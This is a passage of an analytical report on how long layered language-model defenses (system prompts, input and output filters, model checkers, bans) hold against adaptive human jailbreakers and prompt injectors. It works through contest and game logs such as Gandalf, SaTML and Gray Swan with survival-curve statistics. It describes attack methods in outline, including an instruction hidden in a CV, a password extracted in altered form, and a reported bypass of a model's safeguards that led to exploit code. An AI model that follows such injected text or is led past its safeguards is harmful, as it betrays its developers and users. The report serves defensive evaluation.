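# How quickly human attackers adapt to layered language model defenses

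## Layered defenses and what counts as a break

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text in reply to text. Their developers forbid some replies, such as instructions for making a weapon, and companies that build products on the models add their own rules. Because some users want the forbidden replies anyway, developers protect the model, usually with several protections at once, each called a defense layer. This report is about how long a new layer holds against people who keep trying to get past it.

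The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of testing in which the government body's staff posed as attackers. They got past the safeguards of every system they tested, but some systems took minutes and others took many hours. That difference is worth measuring, and people who attack these systems in games, contests and bug bounties (programs that pay outsiders for reporting flaws) leave records that can be used to measure it. These records are easy to misread, though, because a claim that a system "broke in a day" means little without knowing who attacked it and what they counted as success.

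### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its developer forbids. It is an attack by the user on the developer's policy.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the system, which makes it hard to tell apart from a jailbreak. In the indirect form, the attacker never uses the system and instead plants text in something the model will later read, such as a web page or an email. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. An applicant attacks the recruiter, who is the user, by hiding a line in a CV that tells the model to approve it. Some authors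 use "prompt injection" only for the indirect form, so *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025), a study of an online game in which players try to get a model to reveal a password, uses "prompt attack" for the whole family.

Prompt injection works because a model receives its instructions and the material it should process as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with nothing inside it enforcing a boundary between the two. Programmers fixed a similar weakness in databases by sending commands and data separately, but David C doubts that language models will ever get an equivalent fix. If he is right, a defense layer lowers the chance of a successful attack without removing the underlying weakness, and it makes more sense to ask how long the layer will last than whether it works.

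### One request on its way through the layers

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service assistant that knows a staff discount code, and a visitor asks for the code. (A careful developer would keep the code away from the model entirely. The password game works like this on purpose.)

The first layer is the system prompt, the instructions that the shop's developer places before every conversation. It contains the code and an instruction not to reveal it. The visitor sees only the reply, so when the system prompt works, the visitor may just see the assistant politely change the subject.

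An input filter checks the visitor's message before it reaches the model. The filter may be a list of suspicious words or a classifier, a smaller AI model that sorts messages into harmless and suspect. If the filter flags the message, the visitor gets a stock refusal and the message doesn't reach the model.

A message that passes the previous layer can still be refused by the model itself, which the developer has trained to decline some requests. This defense is much harder to observe from outside because the model refuses in its own words or just gives a vague reply. Pfister and colleagues point out that one often cannot tell whether the defense detected anything, and they needed their own classifier to identify refusals in their data.

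An output filter then checks the finished reply, often together with the message that prompted it. If the filter blocks the reply, the visitor again sees a stock refusal, and can't tell which filter was responsible when both use the same wording. Some products give users more information. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when a classifier blocks a request to that model, the user is notified and the request goes to a less capable model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns users that safety checks may slow, pause or stop their work, including legitimate work.

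The layers described so far judge one message at a time. An attempt is one message that the visitor sends as an attack. A session is the visitor's whole series of attempts against the defense, ending in a break or in giving up. A session limit closes the chat after, say, three flagged messages, while an account ban blocks the visitor from logging in for longer. OpenAI also uses a milder measure without such visible signs, applying stricter refusals to accounts that it assesses as higher risk. Limits and bans are the only layers in this chain that penalize failed attempts. When the filters or the model stop an attempt, the visitor can learn from the failure and try again without penalty. However, a visitor with a second account can get around a ban too.

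Stacking layers helps when they fail on different attacks, but it also makes a system less useful. Pfister and colleagues observe that a system blocking every input would be perfectly secure but useless. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, accepting that this would annoy users.

### Why a list of old attacks says so little

The easiest way to test a defense is to run a fixed list of known attacks against it and calculate the attack success rate, which is breaks divided by attempts. This rate is often close to zero, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the defense.

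One reason is that the attacks are out of date. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a comparison of commercial models by the research organization FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) rebuilt published attacks from their underlying mechanism because they expected companies to have patched the exact wording that circulates online. Outdated attacks can fail even against a model with no added defense. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, the fixed attack succeeded against such a model, Claude Haiku 4.5, only 0.3% of the time. Any filter placed in front of that model would therefore score well against the attack, even if the filter blocked nothing.

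An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to how the defense behaves. This use of feedback, more than sophistication, distinguishes adaptive attacks from fixed ones. Under Timm and colleagues' definition, a crude script that keeps querying the target and adjusting is adaptive, while an AI model that rewrites an attack once, without seeing the target's response, still produces a fixed attack.

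Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than fixed ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tuned attacks against each of 12 published defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. Against one, which trains the model to ignore planted instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks of a standard test suite to 96%. Other researchers find smaller gaps. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, on one small model, the best fixed attack on each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the best adaptive attack. On another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

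These experiments used different defenses, tasks and attackers, so their figures are hard to compare. An attacker described as adaptive may still adapt poorly. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a defense for AI agents, reports using an automated optimizer to attack that defense and others. For most combinations of model and defense, the optimizer had no successes to learn from. The paper sensibly does not count this as evidence of robustness.

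The same caution applies to the most encouraging result of this kind. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, while an output filter written in ordinary program code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. A known secret is among the easiest things for program code to detect, yet Pfister and colleagues illustrate their game with a player who gets past a simple text check by obtaining the password in altered form. The 15,000 failed attacks are good evidence that the filter can stop that attacker, but weaker evidence that it would stop an inventive human.

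Fixed lists of jailbreaks are useful for checking that safeguards still cover known attacks. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing for this purpose.

The adaptive results also have a limit. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defense could fail, so they gave their attackers generous computing power and set aside how hard the defense was to break. By their standard, a defense that falls to a cluster of processors running for 24 hours offers no real security. That standard is fair for a defense that has to last forever, but a developer who can replace a defense next month would also want to know how much time and computing power it takes to break.

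### Four clocks

Researchers can measure how long a break takes in attempts, sessions, hours of attackers' work or calendar days. These four measures can give very different results.

The shop switches on a new output filter on Monday morning. By Tuesday evening, 400 people have tried to get the discount code, each making ten attempts over 15 minutes. One succeeds on the tenth attempt, and the other 399 give up.

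| Clock | The successful attacker | All attackers together |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10 | 4,000 |
| Sessions | 1 | 400 |
| Attacker hours | 0.25 | 100 |
| Calendar days since the filter went live | 2 | 2 |

The successful attacker broke the filter with ten messages in fifteen minutes, which on its own makes the filter look flimsy. Its attacker failure rate, the share of sessions that end without a break, is an excellent 99.75%, but the filter still lasted only two days.

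Pfister and colleagues measure security mainly by the attacker failure rate. They also use attacks per exploit, the average number of attempts in sessions that end in a break. For the shop's filter this average is 10, which excludes the 3,990 attempts in the failed sessions. We also don't know how many attempts the attackers in those sessions would have needed, since an eleventh message might have worked. Statisticians handle such unfinished sessions by estimating a survival curve, the share of sessions in which the defense is still unbroken after a given number of attempts.

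Calendar time changes most when the attackers change. One person working ten hours a week would need ten weeks to put in the same 100 hours. A script that sends one attempt a second would make 4,000 attempts in a little over an hour, but if the shop allowed each account only twenty a day, one account would need 200 days. These conversions wrongly assume that all attempts are equally good. Four hundred people will try many different ideas, while one tired person or one script may try the same idea 4,000 times.

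Published reports measure attackers' effort in different units. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes two tests by the UK AI Security Institute. One system's defenses failed after thousands of automated questions and prompts, and another system gave hacking tips after about six hours. Readers can't tell from these figures which system was stronger. Even two figures in hours may not measure the same thing. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, the head of the institute's attack team, calls time to attack a "pretty rough metric" and contrasts one model that was broken in about ten minutes with a later one that took more than seven hours. The team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew, so the ten minutes don't include the time someone else had spent inventing the attack.

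### Three events that all go by the name of break

The visitor who got the discount code got one bad answer. Many screenshots that circulate on social media likewise show only that a model once produced something its developer had forbidden.

A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across a set of forbidden requests. Davies compares it to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information over the many exchanges that a harmful project would need. Researchers choose how much of the set it must cover. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking. With a stricter threshold, they would have counted fewer universal jailbreaks in the same models.

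A break can also mean an attack that many people can use. A universal jailbreak may not meet this standard, since an expert may need days and unusual skill to make it work and may tell only the developer, while anyone who can copy text can use a narrow trick posted on a public forum. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking has separate scores for how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could obtain it. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero on the last of these.

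These distinctions had consequences in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, and on June 12 the US government placed export controls on it after learning that researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic took the model offline for everybody. It described the bypass as minor because weaker models could find the same flaws, every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the bypass minor, but outsiders can check its comparison with other models. Depending on the definition of a break, the defense either broke within three days of release or had not broken when the controls ended on June 30.

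What counts as a break depends on what the defense protects. In a password game, one answer that reveals the password is enough, because the password is then no longer secret. Success is also unambiguous, since the player must enter the correct password to advance.

A single success can also be enough against an AI agent, a model that can act through tools such as email or file storage. An injected instruction that makes the agent forward a confidential file does harm even if it would not work on anything else. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker will do the worst that direct access to the agent's tools would allow. If the same text works on every customer's copy of the agent, reuse by other attackers becomes the larger worry. The measure to watch is then the defense's useful life, the calendar time until a working attack is available to the attackers who matter.

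A single answer matters much less when the request is for dangerous biological information. In the threat model behind its stricter safeguards for weapons risks, Anthropic expects that an attacker would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, so the more useful measure is how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak. Finding one is still an imperfect proxy for harm. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that its tests measure whether a model complies, and that a compliant answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. The harm also depends on who has the jailbreak. One posted on a public forum might help a would-be poisoner, while one that a government tester reports privately to the developer would not.

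## Choosing attack logs and estimating attempts to a break

If the shop had saved only the message that got the discount code, nobody could tell whether it was the first attempt or the four-thousandth. Many published collections of attacks have this problem. Their compilers wanted material for testing models, so they left out the failed attempts that would show how hard each success was.

To measure how quickly attackers adapt, an analyst needs a log that identifies the attacker behind each attempt, so that the attempts can be sorted into sessions. The log has to give the order of the attempts, or preferably their times, because a count of attempts cannot be converted into hours or days without times. It also has to record the outcome of each attempt and the defense it faced, and to include the sessions that failed.

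An attack log should note the defense each attempt faced, because defenses can change during data collection. In October and November 2024, Pfister and colleagues ran a randomized trial inside Gandalf, the password game. For the first three weeks, the system prompt of one level contained a wrong password next to the right one. They believe this made little difference, though they did not check. Anyone who uses that level's data can split it at October 21, when the researchers fixed the mistake.

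### What the public logs contain

Gandalf-RCT is the data from that trial. In the 2024 SaTML contest, held at an academic conference on machine learning security, teams wrote defenses for a secret in a system prompt and then attacked each other's defenses. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes the contest's rules and records. In HackAPrompt, the subject of *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), players tried to make a model print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. In the online game Tensor Trust, players write defenses and attack those of other players. In LLMail-Inject, 839 participants planted instructions in emails that an AI assistant would read.

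The company Gray Swan AI has run large contests to attack AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers one from spring 2025, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a later one.

| Log | Attacker | Order or time | Defense faced | Outcome | Failures | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf-RCT | Anonymous code per player | Time of each prompt | Level, task and model | Password guesses | Included | Public |
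| SaTML 2024 | User and team | Order within a chat, no times listed | Full text of prompt and filters | Correct guess of the secret | Included | Public |
| HackAPrompt, practice prompts | Anonymous | Dates, at least in the organizers' copy | Challenge and model | Target text produced or not | Included | Public |
| HackAPrompt, leaderboard entries | – | – | Challenge and model | Target text produced or not | Few | Public |
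| Tensor Trust | – | – | Prompt written by a player | – | – | Released for research |
| LLMail-Inject | – | – | Defense, model and retrieval setup | Unauthorized action by the assistant | Included | Public |
| Gray Swan 2025 | Organizers only | Organizers only | Scenario and model | Policy violation, as judged | Organizers only | Attacks held back for a private leaderboard |
| Gray Swan 2026 | Organizers and partners | Organizers and partners | Scenario and model | Harmful action and its concealment, as judged | Not in the public part | 95 attacks public |

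A dash means that the contest's summary descriptions don't specify the point, so an analyst should check the files before planning work that depends on them.

Gandalf-RCT is the best choice for most purposes, but sessions have to come from the full file, which holds 279,675 prompts and 59,535 password guesses. A smaller file from Lakera, the company behind the game, is *gandalf rct subsampled*, a sample of 18,000 prompts with the time, player, model and defense for each. Pfister and colleagues drew this sample to sort attacks by type, and on most levels they took at most two prompts from any player, so its sessions are incomplete. Its column for success is also empty.

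The SaTML log is nearly as good for counting attempts, but it has no timestamps, so it can't be used to estimate how many hours a break took. HackAPrompt's practice prompts are anonymous, so forty failures in a row could come from one player or from forty. Its leaderboard entries are mostly finished work. Schulhoff and colleagues report that 83.2% of them succeeded, compared with 7.7% of the practice prompts, but these rates don't measure how long players took.

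All 95 public attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 contest succeeded, so they are useful for testing models but not for measuring how quickly attackers succeed. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart received the full data, while each participating lab received the attacks on its own models and on open ones. There is good reason to withhold the rest, since anyone could reuse a published attack, but outsiders therefore can't recompute the contest's figures.

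### From a log to a survival curve

The analyst first has to decide what a session is. In Gandalf, it is one player's attempts on one level. In the SaTML log, it could be one user's or one team's attempts on one defense, because several users could attack for the same team. Debenedetti and colleagues count 1,800 pairings of a user with a defense, 747 of them with a success, which gives an attacker failure rate of 58.5%. Counting by team gives 1,186 pairings, 610 of them with a success, and the rate drops to 48.6%. Counting by user suits a developer who expects lone attackers, and counting by team suits one who expects organized groups.

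Estimates of attempts to a break also depend on what counts as an attempt. In the 2026 Gray Swan contest, participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and submit the attack for judging only if the response seemed promising. The contest's 8,648 successes are 12.8% of the attacks participants submitted but 3.2% of all the attacks they tried. The 3.2% rate better reflects the effort they spent.

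Next, the analyst discards everything after the first break in each session and marks sessions without a break as censored. The length of a censored session is only a lower bound on the attempts needed.

Take ten invented sessions against one layer. Four end in a break, at attempts 3, 5, 8 and 12. The other six stop unbroken after 4, 6, 10, 15, 20 and 20 attempts. The standard way to get a survival curve from such data is the Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live when some of them leave the study early. At each attempt where a break occurred, one takes the share of running sessions that got through it unbroken. The curve is the running product of these shares:

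S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all attempts up to t at which a break occurred

Here d is the number of breaks at an attempt and n is the number of sessions that reached it.

| Attempt | Sessions that reached it | Breaks | Share that got through | Survival curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.66 |
| 12 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.49 |

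Only eight sessions reached attempt 5, because one had broken the layer and another had stopped after four attempts. The session that stopped counts for the attempts it made and then leaves the calculation. The median is the attempt at which the curve first falls to one half or lower, here attempt 12.

The two measures that Pfister and colleagues use give a different impression. The attacker failure rate is 6/10, or 0.6. Attacks per exploit is (3 + 5 + 8 + 12)/4, or 7, well below the median of 12. It is lower because it averages only over attackers who succeeded, and most people who would have needed twenty or thirty attempts give up first. The attacker failure rate includes everyone, but it counts a person who left after four attempts the same as one who left after twenty, so it depends on the attackers' patience as well as on the defense.

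Suppose all six people who failed had left after one attempt. The failure rate would still be 0.6 and attacks per exploit would still be 7, but the median would fall to 5, because only four people gave the layer a serious try and all four broke it. If all six had stayed for 20 attempts, those two measures would still not change, but the curve would level off at 0.6 and the median would lie somewhere beyond 20.

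The hazard at any attempt is the number of breaks divided by the number of sessions that reached it. The hazard's rise in the table from 1/10 to 1/8, 1/6 and 1/4 is misleading evidence that attackers improve quickly, because the table omits every attempt without a break, where the estimated hazard is zero. Pooling attempts is safer. Over attempts 1 to 10, the ten sessions made 76 attempts and 3 breaks, a hazard of 3.9% per attempt. Over attempts 11 to 20, they made 27 attempts and 1 break, or 3.7%, so these data show no sign of learning.

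Ten sessions are too few for a firm median. If the player who quit after attempt 10 had stayed and failed three more times, the curve would have ended at 0.525 and there would be no median to report. A published curve should therefore include the number of sessions still running at each point and a range of uncertainty. The range can be estimated by resampling the log at random many times and recomputing the curve each time. It's better to resample whole players than single sessions, because one player's sessions on different levels tend to be similar.

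One can compare two layers by reading their curves at the same number of attempts, chosen so that many sessions against each layer reached it. If one curve is at 0.8 after ten attempts and the other is at 0.6, the weaker layer let through twice the share of attackers. This works even when neither layer has a median, which is common for good defenses. Statisticians also use the log-rank test, which compares the number of breaks against each layer with the number expected if both were equally strong. The test can miss a real difference when the curves cross, for instance when one layer is better at stopping beginners and the other is better at stopping experts.

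### Who leaves the log and who stays

The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that people who quit would have done as well from then on as the people who carried on. In practice people often quit because they are stuck. Their chances were worse than average, so the curve falls too fast and the defense looks weaker than it is. The defense can also look stronger than it is if skilled attackers leave early. Participants in the Gray Swan contests could switch freely between targets, and a skilled attacker may abandon a hard one for easier prize money.

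A log can show some signs that a player was stuck, such as quitting after a run of blocked messages or repeating earlier prompts at the end. But it can't show what a person who quit would have done next. An analyst can still work out the extremes. If none of the six people who quit in the invented example would ever have broken the layer, the curve ends at 0.6 and there is no median. If all six would have broken it on their next attempt, the median is 8. The estimate of 12 falls within this wide range, which only better data would narrow. An organizer could collect such data by paying participants to make a fixed number of attempts regardless of their results.

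Players can also leave for reasons other than being stuck. In the Gandalf trial, they could return to the classic version of the game at any time, and about 70% of all prompts went to the classic levels even when every visitor saw the trial first.

Games with levels have a related problem, because weak players drop out before the later ones. A defense that only the remaining players face will look weaker than it would against newcomers. Players who reach a late level will usually have needed fewer attempts than average on the early ones. Pfister and colleagues partly addressed this by putting three middle levels in random order for each player, so that each level faced a similar group. They still limit their comparison between models to the security that each defense added to the previous level, because a model that was harder to beat on that level left a more skilled group of players for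 the next. Where a log has no randomization, the best substitute is to compare the same players on both layers.

Even with random assignment, the odds of facing each model can change during a trial. On October 23, 2024, Pfister and colleagues raised a new player's chance of facing GPT-4 from 10% to 37.5% and lowered the chance of facing GPT-3.5 from 60% to 25% to fill gaps in their data. People who attacked GPT-4 therefore tended to arrive later. If late arrivals were more experienced, GPT-4 would look weaker than it was. Comparing the models separately before and after that date removes most of this bias.

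### What prizes, scripts and practice do to the numbers

Contest rules affect how teams attack, and therefore what the log contains. In the SaTML contest, a team's base score for breaking a defense started at 1,050 points and dropped by 50 for every scored chat, reaching zero after 21. Practice chats against the same defense, with a different secret, did not lower the score. Teams therefore had reason to develop an attack in practice and use it in as few scored chats as possible, so the scored chats alone might suggest that attackers get through in one or two tries. The log marks which chats were scored, so an analyst can combine a team's practice and scored chats against one defense into a single session.

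Grouping chats into sessions also removes most labeling errors. Debenedetti and colleagues note that a team could extract a secret in pieces over several chats and get credit only for the last chat, or could extract it in one chat and submit the guess from another. They found both to be rare, and neither matters much when all the chats belong to the same session.

Other contests gave people reasons to keep attacking after they had won. HackAPrompt awarded more points for shorter prompts, and Schulhoff and colleagues found that prompt lengths fell towards the deadline, which they attribute to players optimizing their entries. In the 2025 Gray Swan contest, part of the prize money depended on the total number of breaks, which gave people a reason to reuse an attack wherever it still worked. Repeated wins are easy to find in a log, and cutting each session at its first break removes them. The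 SaTML log has 5,461 successful chats but only 610 pairings of a team with a defense it broke, so almost nine in ten successful chats repeated an earlier break.

Scripts are harder to deal with because one script can contribute more attempts than hundreds of people, and then any rate per attempt mostly describes the script. The SaTML organizers encouraged teams to automate their attacks, and some of the best HackAPrompt teams built tools to test prompts in bulk. A script's attempts may arrive seconds apart or share the same opening words. The 137,063 SaTML chats began with 40,878 different first messages, but only 6,402 different openings when compared by their first 20 characters. An analyst can give every attacker equal weight and report scripts separately. Deleting scripts would be a mistake, because real attackers use them too.

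Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates of an attack on the same model and scenario. This is reasonable for counting different ideas but can undercount effort. Models usually answer with some randomness, so sending the same text again is a second attempt, and when the contest's organizers reran successful attacks, many failed on the model they had originally broken. HackAPrompt's organizers reduced this randomness as far as they could when they scored leaderboard entries, so a repeated entry there adds almost nothing. Whether to keep duplicates depends on how the target was set up and what the analyst wants to count.

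Practice before the log begins can look like fast learning. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) also announced a second round that reused two scenarios from the first. A returning participant might break one on the first attempt with a method that took days to develop the previous winter. The organizers had added a blocklist based on earlier submissions, which makes it harder to reuse old texts, so the net effect of earlier participation is hard to guess. The Gandalf trial has the same weakness, because the game had been online for more than a year when the trial began.

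Someone whose first attempt is a long, polished text has probably practiced before. If accounts carry over between rounds, the analyst can add attempts from earlier rounds to the count. Otherwise, the organizers can ask participants about their experience and report newcomers' results separately.

### Individual learning and shared knowledge

If the break rate doubles during a contest, attackers may have learned from their own failures or picked up methods from each other. The rate could also rise without any learning if beginners dropped out. A developer would want to know which happened, because new attackers can use a shared method from the start but can't draw on someone else's experience.

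Measuring individual learning requires following the same people across comparable defenses. Gandalf's middle levels are useful for this because players meet them in random order. Each level is equally likely to come first or third, so if players need fewer attempts on their third level than on their first, practice is a likely reason. The comparison should include only players who tried all three levels, because otherwise those counted in the third position would be a stronger group than those counted in the first.

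Newcomers' results can suggest that attackers are benefiting from shared knowledge. If people who join in the fourth week need fewer attempts in their first session than people who joined in the first week, their own practice in the contest can't explain the difference. Results against a model that enters late give a similar hint. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 Gray Swan contest near the end, after participants had spent weeks attacking other models, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated the success rate against it.

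Such a jump does not prove that attackers shared anything, because one participant with a good template can raise the crowd's success rate. In the 2026 contest, breaks against several models began to accumulate faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found effective attacks and were reusing them. They also identified five attack templates that worked across several scenarios and models, and four of these each came from a single person. Checking whether the same template later appears under other accounts would help to distinguish sharing from one person's reuse.

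A change in the mix of participants is the easiest explanation for a rising success rate to overlook. For example, the first week might have 90 beginners, who succeed on 2% of their attempts, and 10 experts, who succeed on 10%. If everyone makes the same number of attempts, the overall rate is 2.8%. If 80 of the beginners have left by the fourth week, the rate rises to 6%, although nobody has improved. Computing the rate only for people active in both weeks would show no change.

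Within sessions, the mix changes in the opposite direction, because strong attackers tend to break the defense sooner and leave. Suppose half the attackers have a 20% chance of success at every attempt and the other half have a 2% chance. The hazard is 11% at the first attempt and about 4% at the eleventh, when most of those still trying are weak. An analyst could easily mistake this drop for attackers running out of ideas.

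### What a run of failures proves

Attacks per exploit is undefined when nobody succeeds, as happened with one model on Gandalf's hardest level. The survival curve is then a flat line at 1, which looks like perfect security even if only three people tried, so a simple bound is more informative.

If attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of a break, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For any larger p, the chance of n straight failures would be below 5%. After 100 failures in a row, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the break rate is below about 3%, and after 1,000 failures that it is below about 0.3%. This is an upper bound, and the true rate may be much lower.

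The formula gives a bound of 0.02% per attempt for the program-code filter that leaked nothing in 15,000 automated attacks. This bound holds only for more attempts of the same kind, and only if the 15,000 attacks were independent. If they were really 50 ideas in 300 slightly different wordings each, n would be closer to 50 than to 15,000, and the bound would be closer to 6%.

Human attackers also violate the assumption by learning. Debenedetti and colleagues report that the most successful SaTML attackers figured out exactly how a defense worked before they beat it. An attacker like that may fail fifty times while studying a filter and then succeed on the next two attempts. Someone estimating from the fifty failures alone would have put the break rate below 6%.

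Counting attackers is therefore safer than counting attempts. If 400 people attack a layer separately and all of them fail, the bound is 3/400, so at most about 0.75% of similar people would break it in sessions of similar length. At that rate, another 1,000 attackers would produce seven or eight breaks on average, and almost certainly at least one. To lower the bound to one expected break per 1,000 attackers, the developer would need 3,000 people to attack the layer and all fail.

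## The cost of each added layer in the Gandalf trial

The randomized trial inside the Gandalf game is the clearest public experiment on how many more attempts an attacker needs when a developer adds a layer. Pfister and colleagues ran it from October 1 to November 7, 2024, and collected 279,675 prompts from about 15,400 players. The average player tried two or three levels and sent about eight prompts on each.

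The trial used three OpenAI models that are now long out of date: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. Its figures are therefore useful for studying how layers combine, but not for judging how strong any current product is. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) covers a later version of the game, which randomly assigned players to one of seven newer models, but to compare models rather than layers.

### Six levels and three applications

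The system prompt contains the password on every level, and the levels differ in what protects it.

| Level | Defense in the general application |
|---|---|
| A | None. The model knows the password and has no instruction to protect it |
| B | One sentence telling the model not to reveal the password |
| C1 | B, plus a text check that blocks messages containing "password" or "secret" and replies containing the password |
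| C2 | B, plus a checker: a second call to the same model, which reads the message and the reply and decides whether the player has extracted the password |
| C3 | A much longer system prompt, with detailed rules and examples of allowed and forbidden requests |
| D | The long prompt of C3, the text check of C1 and the checker of C2 together |

The general application is an open-ended chatbot. In the summarization application, the model summarizes whatever text the player submits, which imitates indirect prompt injection. In the topic application, the model may only talk about wizards. Pfister and colleagues adapted the defenses to each application. For example, the text check in the topic application blocks any message that does not contain the word "wizard".

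The game randomly assigned each player a model, an application and an order for the C levels. Everyone started with levels A and B, and only players who had beaten all three C levels reached D. The odds of being assigned each model and application changed on October 23. Summarization's share of new players rose from a third to 45%, and the general application's share fell to 18%.

### What the layers cost attackers

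The attacker failure rates were:

| Model and application | A | B | C1 | C2 | C3 | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, general | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5, summarization | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5, topic | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o-mini, general | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini, summarization | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
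| GPT-4o-mini, topic | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4, general | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4, summarization | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4, topic | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The figures for attacks per exploit were:

| Model and application | A | B | C1 | C2 | C3 | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, general | 1.4 | 4.3 | 21.1 | 4.4 | 28.2 | 42.1 |
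| GPT-3.5, summarization | 1.3 | 6.8 | 18.1 | 9.9 | 29.2 | 43.4 |
| GPT-3.5, topic | 1.3 | 4.6 | 15.2 | 7.8 | 14.4 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, general | 1.5 | 7.1 | 22.3 | 16.3 | 35.4 | none succeeded |
| GPT-4o-mini, summarization | 1.3 | 9.8 | 17.5 | 35.8 | 46.6 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, topic | 1.5 | 10.3 | 13.5 | 16.8 | 12.8 | 62.3 |
| GPT-4, general | 1.4 | 4.7 | 16.4 | 13.9 | 33.9 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4, summarization | 1.3 | 5.1 | 14.0 | 27.5 | 139.0 | 35.0 |
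| GPT-4, topic | 1.3 | 7.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 19.1 | 14.7 |

For GPT-3.5 in the general application, one protective sentence tripled the attempts a winner needed, from 1.4 to 4.3. Compared with that 4.3, winners needed about five times as many attempts against the text check and more than six times as many against the long prompt. The checker seems to have added almost no attempts.

These comparisons understate what the C layers add to B. C2 includes everything in B, and an extra filter can only block more, yet its failure rate is 0.15 against B's 0.21. C2's rate is lower because everyone who reached it had already beaten B. In the wizard application with GPT-4o-mini, the rate falls further, from 0.73 at B to 0.41 at C1. If the players at C2 had faced B again, they would probably have needed fewer than 4.3 attempts, so the checker added more than the 0.1 attempts found by subtraction. Comparing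 the C levels with each other is safer because they came in random order and so had similar players.

The applications are also easy to compare at level B, since nearly everyone got past A. With GPT-3.5, 21% of players failed at B in the general application, 34% in the wizard application and 68% in summarization. The summarization prompt at this level just told the model to summarize the text in one sentence and gave it a few examples. Narrowing the model's task thus stopped more players than explicitly forbidding it to reveal the password. Developers of open-ended chatbots can't use this defense, but many products only need to perform a narrow task.

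A layer's value also depends on the model used. The long prompt worked best with GPT-4 in all three applications, and Pfister and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at following long, detailed instructions. However, the text check in the general application stopped fewer players with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5.

### Why the checker was weak

Pfister and colleagues give two reasons for the checker's poor result. The checker used the same model as the chatbot, so an attack that worked on one was likely to work on the other. It also recognized attacks that closely resembled the examples in its instructions but was worse at recognizing new ones than the researchers had expected.

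The checker also had to classify a reply as either giving the password away or not, which was hard when players asked for only partial information. Pfister and colleagues found such requests especially effective against checkers of this kind.

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 did better as checkers than GPT-3.5. In the general application, attackers' failure rate at C2 was 0.56 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.39 with GPT-4. In summarization, where the checker could also block any reply that was not a summary, the rates were 0.88 and 0.82. A second model can therefore be useful as a filter, despite GPT-3.5's 4.4 attempts. Pfister and colleagues warn against ranking the types of defense, because they put more work into the long prompt than into the checker. They also never tried a checker built on a different model from the chatbot, which would be the obvious way to avoid the shared weakness.

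### Whether layers multiply

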